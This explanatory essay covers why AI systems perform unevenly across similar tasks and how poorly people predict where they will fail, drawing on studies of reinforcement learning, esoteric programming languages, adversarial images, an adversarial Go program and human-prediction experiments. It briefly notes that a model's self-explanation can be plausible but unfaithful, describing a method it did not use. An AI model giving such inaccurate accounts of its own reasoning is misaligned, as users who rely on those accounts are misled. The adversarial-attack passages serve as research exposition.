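After learning to predict text, most leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Andrej Karpathy, who popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence", attributes much of the unevenness to this stage. He says models improve fastest at tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code, because they can practise these millions of times. They improve more slowly where success depends on taste or judgement, or where nobody finds out for months whether the answer was right.

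In one common form of this training, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt gets a score:

score = reward − average reward of all the attempts

Say the model tries a problem 16 times and a program marks four answers as correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Each attempt's score is its reward minus that average, so correct attempts score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of practice can therefore improve a skill only if a program can check the answers and the model already sometimes succeeds.

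Karpathy's account fits both the rapid progress in mathematics and o1's improvement on rare tasks. McCoy and colleagues had expected o1 to do well on those tasks because OpenAI had optimised it for reasoning. But checkability alone can't explain what models find hard, because they still do worse than people on ActiveVision and TuringSpace, where a program can mark every puzzle instantly. It also matters whether a company has chosen to train its models on a task.

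Unusual programming languages show this more clearly. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. The models were then given the same problems in five obscure languages, along with the documentation. One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, such as moving along a row of memory cells or adding one to a cell. No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of the five languages.

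A computer can check programs in these languages as easily as Python programs, but hardly anyone needs them, so companies have little reason to train models on them. The languages are also rare in the text that models learn from. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code collections on GitHub labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck and 11 labelled as Shakespeare, a language in which programs look like plays.

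The experiment can't separate three possible causes: little text in these languages, no rewarded practice with them, and their deliberately awkward design. The awkward design would trouble people too. Someone who knows Python would take much longer to write a sorting program in a language with only eight commands, but after reading the documentation they probably wouldn't fail nearly every task.

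### Patterns that people don't use

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network make a mistake, although people see no relevant change. In a typical case, tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph cause a network to label it a gibbon.

The arithmetic inside a network makes this easier than it sounds. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Over very small changes, a network's score for "gibbon" behaves roughly like a weighted sum of these numbers. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each weight has a size of about 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can move every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, always in the direction that raises the score. The total effect is

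150,528 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 6.0

which could easily change the label. If the same small changes went in random directions, most of them would cancel, and the typical effect would be

√150,528 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 0.016

So the network can cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail on a change of the same size that was calculated to fool it. People don't notice either one.

This explains how an attack can work, but not why the network gives weight to such faint patterns. A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT suggests that many of the patterns are useful. They altered photographs slightly so that an existing network put them in the wrong category, then used that category as the label. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures recognised unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint changes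 must therefore have contained patterns that go with cats in ordinary photographs, although people can't see them.

On this view, the network is working as trained when it uses these patterns, because training reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not people use it. The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and other researchers have built some that seem to contain no useful pattern. It also concerns image classifiers, so language models may fail at rope puzzles for a different reason.

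Go is a different kind of example because everything in it is visible. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players for about a decade. Researchers then trained a program solely to beat one of the strongest of them. The attacking program won most of its games against the strong one, although human amateurs could beat it because it was generally a poor player. Its trick was to lure the strong program into forming a ring of stones and then surround the ring. The strong program didn't defend the ring until it was too late. People learned the trick and won with it too.

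A likely reason is that strong Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. Good players seldom produce such rings, so the program had little practice with them, however many games it played. An amateur can handle these positions because the general rule about surrounded stones also applies to rings. The result is more like GPT-4's failure at a shift of 2 than like the altered photographs. In both the Go and GPT-4 cases, a person who knew the rule would apply it to the rare case, but the network's skill depended on the cases that were common in training.

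### Why neighbouring questions differ

These causes explain why a machine has strong and weak spots, but not why users seem to run into the weak ones so often. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It represents questions as points on a line, with similar questions close together. The right answer varies along the line like a random walk, going up or down by a random amount at every step. The system has the right answers only at scattered points, and it estimates the answers between two neighboring points by drawing a straight line from one to the other.

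If a question lies at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

d × (X − d) / X

The error is zero at a known point, 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. Two questions that look alike can therefore have very different errors because only one of them is near a known point.

Gans compares the system to a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres. But a person who crosses the bridge spends only 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

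0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A randomly chosen question, like a random moment in this walk, is four times as likely to fall in a gap that is four times as long. The gap it falls in therefore has an average length of 6.8, although the average gap is 5. The average error within a gap is a sixth of its length, so users see an average error of 6.8 / 6 ≈ 1.13, rather than the 5 / 6 ≈ 0.83 that the average gap would suggest.

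The difference is larger when the known points are completely random. With λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a random question averages 2/λ. The average error is then 1/(3λ) instead of 1/(6λ).

A better model has more known points. If their density doubles, the spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres and every error halves, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans. Gans says this is why jaggedness survives as models improve, but that is true only of relative jaggedness. The actual errors shrink everywhere, and eventually even those in the middle of a long span are small enough for most purposes.

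The model also shows why it helps to know where the weak spots are. A person who can accept an average span of up to 6 metres should stay off the bridge if they can't see the spans, because the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If they can see the spans, they can use the short ones and avoid the long ones.

The model's result depends heavily on two assumptions. It gets the doubling by comparing users' experience with the average gap, but a benchmark of randomly drawn questions would hit the long gaps as often as users do, so its average would be correct. The model also assumes that users ask random questions. In fact they ask many common ones, which also have the most training text, so they could meet less error than the model predicts. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a related paper about organisations, Gans (2026) states more carefully that losses in use exceed those on a benchmark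 exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

The line also hides a problem for human predictions, because questions that look close together to a person may be far apart for a model. Shifts of 1, 2 and 3 look adjacent to people, but GPT-4's scores of 82%, 2% and 76% suggest that its skill didn't carry over from one to the next. This mismatch may explain some of the failures that seem sudden to people.

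### Which causes predict failures in advance?

People can usually find a cause on this list that fits a failure after it happens, but it is harder to use the list to predict which tasks a system will fail.

| Cause | Use for prediction | Effect of longer reasoning or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable answers and rare tasks | Good for saying which of two similar tasks is harder | Rarity matters much less for o1, improbable answers still matter |
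| Letters inside tokens | Fair for spelling and counting | Probably small once the model writes out the letters or runs code |
| Pictures encoded once | Fair for tracing and comparing | Reasoning helps little, tools help with some tasks |
| Rewarded skills | Good for people who know what a company trained on | More practice is the direct remedy |
| Patterns that people don't use | Poor without a computer search for failures | Longer search reduced the Go program's losses but didn't end them |
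| Scattered known points | Predicts unevenness but not where it is | Not part of the basic model |

Explanations based on the training objective have the best record of predicting which tasks are hard for models. McCoy and colleagues derived predictions from how models learn and tested them on seven pairs of common and rare tasks. The common version was easier in all seven. They even predicted particular wrong answers, such as "own" for "owl". But they chose tasks unusual enough for GPT-4 to fail, so their results don't show how much of a model's everyday error comes from the training objective.

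The failures on ActiveVision support the prediction that tasks requiring repeated looking are hard for models. They are weaker evidence of why, since a model might also fail such puzzles because it had never practised them.

Karpathy's account would be the most useful for forecasting if companies published what they train on, but they mostly don't. Outsiders can easily argue in a circle, saying that a skill improved because the company rewarded it and then taking the improvement as evidence of the reward. They can avoid this when they have a separate reason to expect that a skill wasn't trained, as with the obscure programming languages.

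Those languages also provide the best evidence on tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six models edit files, run their programs without limit and submit each solution up to three times. GPT-5.4, which had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems in the earlier study, now solved 79 of 80. It wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and rarely wrote Brainfuck directly. This let it name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method but kept the other tools, it solved 29.

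So most of the original failure came from having to express a solution in an awkward form, and GPT-5.4 avoided this by working in a language far more common in its training data. Rarity also mattered less than it had seemed. With tools available, the design of a language predicted difficulty better than the amount of public code did. Whitespace, a language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks, has 125 repositories on GitHub against Brainfuck's 2,028, yet five of the six agents solved more than 80% of its problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 81.3% in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck.

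But tools help some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems alone, 12 with written advice based on what the strongest agents had done, and 64 with a library of ready-made Python helpers. With the same library, Haiku went from 4 to 7. The same language can be almost trivial for one model with tools and nearly impossible for another, so a forecast based on any of these causes also has to specify the model and what it is allowed to use.

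## How well do people predict where a system will fail?

Few users know enough about a system to predict its failures from causes like these, so many rely on their own sense of what is hard. Human projection is the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for a machine, and that tasks that are similar for people are also similar for a machine. Experiments since 2023 show that people project a good deal, but less than they would if they treated a machine as an average person.

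### Predictions about school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test for schoolchildren. About 40 adults recruited online answered each problem, and Dreyfuss and Raux measured its difficulty for people by the share who got it wrong. The researchers also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5.

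ChatGPT answered 82% of the problems correctly, compared with 67% for people, but how hard a problem was for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easiest ones, which more than 90% of people solved.

In the main experiment, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant worked through ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. Participants earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. Neither group heard about the other, so the experiment didn't prompt them to compare machines with people.

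Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 points for a person (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65). Participants predicted ChatGPT's overall success rate well, with an average prediction of 80% that was very close to its real score, but they were poor at predicting which problems it would fail.

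| | Expected of ChatGPT | Expected of a person | ChatGPT's actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest problems | about 90% | about 85% | about 80% |
| Hardest problems | about 65% | about 30% | about 80% |

Someone with these expectations would mistakenly give ChatGPT the easiest problems and correctly give it the hardest ones. The 65% they expect on the hardest problems is too low, but a wrong prediction matters only when it changes a decision.

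The slope for ChatGPT is half as steep as the slope for people, which might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux found another likely reason: participants thought of ChatGPT as an unusually good student. Among participants who predicted a person's performance, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Anyone who expects a student to solve nearly every problem will also expect a smaller drop in success as problems get harder.

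### What a single failure suggests

Dreyfuss and Raux explain these expectations with what they call the ability model, in which each person or machine has one level of ability and each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty, as in the Rasch model that examiners use. Dreyfuss and Raux also assume that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and that passing a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than passing an easy one.

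Here is a made-up example. A strong student passes an easy task 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. A weak student passes them 60% and 10% of the time. If a teacher starts with even odds that a student is strong, Bayes' rule gives the belief after one failure:

after failing the easy task: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%

after failing the hard task: 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 31%

This is good reasoning about students. Now take machines with the same average abilities, but whose failures have nothing to do with human difficulty. A strong machine passes 77.5% of tasks of either kind, and a weak one passes 35%. After any failure, the right belief that the machine is strong is

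0.225 / (0.225 + 0.65) ≈ 26%

and it doesn't matter which task the machine failed.

| Observation | Belief in "strong" under the ability model | Correct belief for this machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 11% | 26% |
| Fails the hard task | 31% | 26% |
| Passes the easy task | 61% | 69% |
| Passes the hard task | 86% | 69% |

A user who applies the ability model to this machine will lose too much trust when it fails an easy task and gain too much when it passes a hard one. After seeing it fail an easy task, the user expects it to pass only 16% of hard tasks, when the right figure is 46%. After seeing it pass a hard task, the user expects it to pass 90% of easy tasks, when the right figure is 64%.

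Participants' beliefs moved in these directions, though less dramatically. Dreyfuss and Raux asked for a prediction on a hard problem, revealed whether ChatGPT had solved a different one, and asked again. A success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. (These figures come from multiplying their slopes by the gap in difficulty between the problems.)

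Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A user who ignored human difficulty would have to learn about every kind of task separately, which could take a very long time. The harm from projection depends on how closely machine difficulty follows human difficulty, and on their problems it didn't follow at all. On the exams that Li, Chen and colleagues studied, the two were weakly related, so some projection would have been reasonable.

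### Dividing work between people and AI

The ability model also makes it hard to divide work sensibly between people and AI. Suppose a manager gives an AI system only hard problems, and it solves 66% of them, while people solve 23%. Using the ability model, the manager infers that the system is more able than people and therefore better at easy problems too, so the manager gives it those as well. The system solves 66% of the easy problems, while people solve 78%. But the manager looks for one level of ability that fits both results, and the system's lead on hard problems is so large that the best fit is still above the human level. The manager therefore keeps using the system for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects will never settle on a division of work, even when dividing it would be best.

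They tested this with the same success rates. Participants assigned 60 problems one at a time, half of them easy and half hard, to a random person or to the AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. They then made a final decision about ten easy and ten hard problems. The expected numbers of correct answers were

people for easy problems, AI for hard ones: 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4

AI for all: 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2

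people for all: 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1

One group of 59 worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another group of 58 worked with the same AI, described as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% over-adopted, meaning they chose the AI for everything, and 55% chose the best division. In the black-box group, 15% over-adopted and 73% chose the best division.

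These results suggest that a human-like presentation encourages projection, but the groups were small, so 34% and 15% are only about 20 and 9 people. An earlier, larger sample also showed less over-adoption with the black box, but it didn't show more people choosing the best division, apparently because many participants misjudged which problems people found hard. The instructions for the later sample said that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI in general, which explains only part of the difference.

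Some of the over-adoption may be due to chance. A participant who sent 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as people. More than half of the participants in each group found the division of tasks that full projection rules out. So most people can learn where a machine is weaker, at least when they can see every result and there are only two kinds of task.

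### Strange mistakes

People also expect a system to share their sense of which things are similar. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that staff have checked. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

Some of these failures look much stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but a person could mishear the question that way. A discussion of baby food brands is equally useless, and hardly anyone would make that mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux collected five such pairs of real failures. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless but not equally reasonable.

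A group of 905 current or expecting parents then saw three helpful answers from the chatbot, Dewey, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were of the reasonable kind for about half of the parents and of the strange kind for the rest. Belief in Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the strange failures than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. Of the parents who saw strange failures, 39% then chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, about 6 of them (1.3%) had used Dewey, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3%).

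Dreyfuss and Raux consider the extra loss of trust unjustified, since most of Dewey's answers are useful and it measures similarity differently from people. These reasons don't quite show that the parents were mistaken. The parents didn't know how good Dewey was, so they had to judge what sort of chatbot would confuse car seats with baby food. If bad chatbots make strange errors more often than good ones do, it is sensible to lose more trust after a strange error. The experiment shows that people react strongly to strange errors, but finding out whether they overreact would require comparing many chatbots.

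### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in areas from law to arithmetic. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their first estimate.

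For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This suggests they don't believe in a single ability that covers every subject, and that they project mainly within areas that seem related. To get more informative pairs, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT scored the first higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways, even when they are wrong.

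Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones did. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Most of the misjudgements that Vafa and colleagues describe are ones people would make about a student. After seeing Meta's Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem about income and saving, people became more confident that it could do a line of simple arithmetic, but it couldn't. The model also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football match, then failed at a nearly identical question.

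Because of such misjudgements, a stronger model can be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and gets no errors. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, and so get wrong answers in single-variable calculus. If the user has the same number of questions of each kind, the second model gives as many wrong answers as extra right ones, so it is worse overall if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

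To test this on real models, they scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's answers. If b is the belief that an answer will be right, the score is

b, if the answer is right

α × (1 − b), if it is wrong

and they divide the total by the highest possible total. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. A user for whom α = 1 should rely on the model when b is above 50%, and a user for whom α = 99 should do so only when b is above 99%.

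With α = 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, it scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when errors have serious consequences.

The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think, since nobody asked people about these eight models by name. Dividing by the highest possible total also hides the main advantage of a strong model, which is that it gives fewer wrong answers. With α = 99, nearly all of the score depends on how much people doubt the wrong answers, not on how many there are. Suppose that GPT-4 gets 20% of questions wrong and people give those answers a 62% chance of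 being right, while Alpaca gets 60% wrong and people give those a 61% chance. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough measure of misplaced trust, which is 0.12 for GPT-4 and 0.37 for Alpaca, so a cautious user would still be better off with GPT-4.

### Expecting machines to be equally good at everything

People notice that a machine is better at some subjects than at others, but they underestimate the differences. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The AI systems were about as accurate on each topic as the people they were compared with.

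Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points (out of 12) higher than they did, and another person to score 0.8 points higher. Feedback reduced this difference, but even after 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory, the family of methods that includes the Rasch model. Normally it estimates abilities from people's real scores. Here they applied it to the scores that participants expected:

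expected score depends on (perceived ability − perceived difficulty)

One version of the model assumes that participants see the AI as having a single ability, while another assumes they see a separate ability for each of the four topics. The four-ability version was better at predicting participants' later estimates. It typically assigned about 18% probability to the exact number a participant would name, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for a blind guess among the 13 possible scores.

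So the strict form of the ability model is too simple. But participants expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of people. Abilities were actually related to about the same degree in AI and people. Participants therefore expected too little of the AI on its best topics and too much on its worst, even after feedback.

Another of their results seems to conflict with projection. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set also expected less of other people, but not much less of the AI. Their estimates for the AI were easiest to explain without reference to their views of their own abilities or of the questions' difficulty. This may be because people project less when they think of a task as remembering than when they think of it as reasoning. A trivia question is hard for someone who doesn't know the fact, but people probably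 assume that a computer has the fact stored. A mathematics problem has to be worked out, so its difficulty may seem to apply to anyone who tries it.

### Predicting choices that have no right answer

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studied decisions about money, where the best choice depends on what a person wants. Participants made choices about taking risks, waiting for a later payment and sharing with others, and they played strategic games. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

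In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual predictions also followed the participant's own choices, so a cautious person tended to expect a cautious machine. He and colleagues describe both effects with one formula:

predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average person's choice + r × (AI's choice − average person's choice)

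Someone who understood the AI perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose that the average person would put $50 into a risky investment, a cautious participant would put in $30, and the AI puts in $80. With the made-up values ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.3, the cautious participant predicts

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = $51

which is $29 too low.

People also project their own preferences onto other people to a similar extent. But their predictions of other people were much more accurate, because other people are more like them.

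He and colleagues show mathematically that such errors can make a better AI harmful. Take a user with average preferences who would lose 10 units of value by making a decision without the AI. Using the AI would lose the user 44 units, because its choices differ from the user's wishes. But with r = 0.5 the user expects to lose only r² × 44 = 11, and so correctly decides without the AI. If the company then improves the AI so that the true loss is 36, the user expects to lose 9, hands over the decision, and ends up 26 units worse off than before. People with unusual preferences may be safer, because they are less inclined to assume that the AI's choices will match their preferences.

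### What misjudgement costs at work

The "jagged frontier" experiment by Dell'Acqua and his colleagues shows how such errors can harm professionals' work. In 2023, the researchers tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced better work. The researchers also chose one business problem that looked similar but that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. On this problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

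Access to GPT-4 made skilled consultants do worse on a problem they could have solved themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this loss to consultants misjudging whether GPT-4 could do the task. That is the natural explanation, but the lower scores don't show what the consultants expected. Some may have doubted GPT-4 and still found its argument convincing, or used it because the experiment provided it.

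Overestimating a system may be more dangerous than underestimating it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited time among projects that an AI system helps with. As the system improves, the worker should spend less time on each project and complete more of them. A worker who overestimates the system spends too little time on each. If ten careful projects succeed 90% of the time and forty rushed ones succeed 20% of the time, the worker goes from nine successes to eight, even though the AI has improved. A worker who underestimates the system gains less from an improvement than they could, but doesn't end up worse off. Qi and Wang don't test this result on real workers.

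### Guessing what a network sees

People also seem able to predict some odd machine errors. In 2019 the psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images that networks had confidently mislabelled, including patterns that look like nonsense. Participants guessed the network's label, typically by choosing between that label and an alternative. They did better than chance in eight experiments with five sets of images. A pattern that a network labels a baseball, for instance, may resemble a baseball in ways that people can also see.

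In 2020 Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks, and the level of agreement depended heavily on the choice of images and alternatives. They found no agreement for images made by some well-known methods.

Simple arithmetic shows why the alternatives matter so much. Suppose that a network has 1,000 possible labels, and a person looking at a pattern can tell only that the right one is among 100 labels for round things. If the wrong alternative is random, it is not a round thing about 90% of the time, and the person then chooses correctly. In the other 10% of cases the person has to guess. The total is

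0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

but the same person would name the exact label only 1% of the time. A high score on a choice between two labels can therefore come from very rough knowledge.

Zhou and Firestone's result shows that people's sense of similarity is sometimes a useful guide to a network's errors. But their participants looked at images that had already fooled a network. A user deciding whether to trust a network's label for an ordinary photograph isn't told whether the network has been fooled.

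### Experienced users and newer models

Experience with AI doesn't seem to help people predict it much. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that participants who had used generative AI more were better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, or that they projected much less onto the model.

Specialists can be wrong about AI even in their own work. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards they still thought they had saved time. They were predicting their speed rather than which tasks the AI would fail. But the trial suggests that experience may teach people so little partly because a programmer who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

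Professional testers can instead underestimate a system, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when a model played its games more efficiently than the foundation expected.

The newest model in these prediction experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024, and the participants were mostly members of the public rather than people who work with AI every day. The experiments therefore can't show how well a heavy user would predict leading models of late 2026, such as Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems, and people who expect it to do well on easy mathematics would then be right. Participants also didn't predict how a model would do on puzzles like tracing a rope through a tangle, where projection would now mislead people most.

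## Do a system's explanations of itself help people predict it?

People who predict a machine's performance without help often assume that tasks they find hard are also hard for the machine. An explanation of how the machine reached an answer could correct that assumption, and language models can write one on request. In experiments, though, explanations have usually improved people's predictions only slightly or not at all. Most of the larger gains reported are from experiments in which another language model made the predictions.

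### Measuring what an explanation adds

Researchers measure simulatability, or how accurately someone can predict a system's output, in two main ways. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. For example, if a network predicts heart disease for a man of 62, the person might be asked what it would predict for a man of 45 with the same test results.

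In both cases, the effect of an explanation is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The second term matters because people can often predict a system fairly well without any explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points. Some researchers also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which here is 30 points, giving 33%.

An explanation can improve people's predictions of a system without teaching them anything about it. Suppose a network labels ten film reviews as positive or negative, and a reader correctly predicts six of the labels. The reader then sees an explanation of each label that includes a line such as "probability of positive: 0.93", and now predicts all ten, a gain of 40 percentage points. But the reader only copied the answers, and will probably be back at six out of ten on new reviews without explanations. Hase and Bansal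 (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that explanations from LIME, a widely used method, include such a probability.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as when a model adds two numbers one way but describes the method taught in schools. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities, and an explanation can have any of them without the others. For example, a complete list of a network's calculations would be faithful, but nobody could use it.

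### Early experiments with people

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well 280 online workers could predict a network, called Vicki, that answers questions about photographs. Vicki's errors had patterns that a person could learn. For instance, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the dominant colour in the picture, even if the object wasn't there. Each worker saw a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different photographs, the first 50 for practice and the other 50 for the test.

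Some workers predicted whether Vicki would be right. Without feedback during practice, they were correct 62.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 58.3% they would have got by always predicting that Vicki would be right. Workers who learned the result after each practice photograph reached about 76%. Others predicted Vicki's exact answer, and feedback raised their accuracy from 21.3% to 51.1%.

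Explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted the network, with or without feedback. One kind showed how confident the network was in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. The others were maps highlighting the parts of the photograph that most influenced the network, and one of these also highlighted the most influential words in the question.

The confidence levels gave people little to learn from, since a program trained to predict Vicki's failures from the same five numbers was right only 61.4% of the time. A program that used the question and one kind of map reached 73.1%, so people may have missed useful information in the maps, although the program had trained on far more than 50 examples. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

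Hase and Bansal ran a stricter test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of networks that judged whether a film review was positive, or whether someone in a census earned more than $50,000 a year. They predicted once without explanations and again after seeing some. In the forward test, the explanations were about other cases, so they couldn't reveal the answers. The networks were wrong on half of the test cases, so a student couldn't do well just by knowing the right label.

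Two of the five kinds of explanation produced a clear gain. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input pushed the output up or down, raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points. A method that compares each input with a typical example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. These were the only clear gains in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in that many. But the groups were so small that the test could easily have missed real gains of several points.

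One example shows how an explanation can be accurate but useless for predicting the system. A network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The students then predicted the rating of an altered sentence, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and some other words also changed. The students could tell from the explanation that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but not what would happen without it. Across all the methods, the students got only seven of 13 predictions for this sentence right.

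The students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve predictions. So a company that asks users whether they like its explanations may learn little about whether the explanations help.

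### People and model judges

Language models explain themselves in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to use than maps or word weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations with yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The predictor saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Hong and Roth altered the questions in seven ways, including swapping a key word for a related one, changing "all" to "some", and adding background facts.

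They ran the test with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4, and with two language models as judges, one weaker and one stronger.

| Predictor | Average gain from explanations |
|---|---|
| 28 people | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |
| Stronger model judge | about 15 points |
| Weaker model judge | about 31 points |

After seeing the explanations, people made only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be chance. But the explanations made them feel that they understood GPT-4 much better, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is worrying because overconfident users are less likely to check the answers.

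In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised people's accuracy by between 1 and 6 points for five of the seven kinds of altered question, made no difference for one and lowered it by 2 points for the other. Their claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and model judges is therefore too strong for people.

Part of the judges' larger gain probably comes from how they were tested. People had to guess every time, while the judges had to decide whether they had enough information to infer the next answer, and could apparently decline to guess. An explanation may have led them to answer more often. The judges were also poor substitutes for people. On the questions that people answered, a judge made the same yes/no prediction as the people only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

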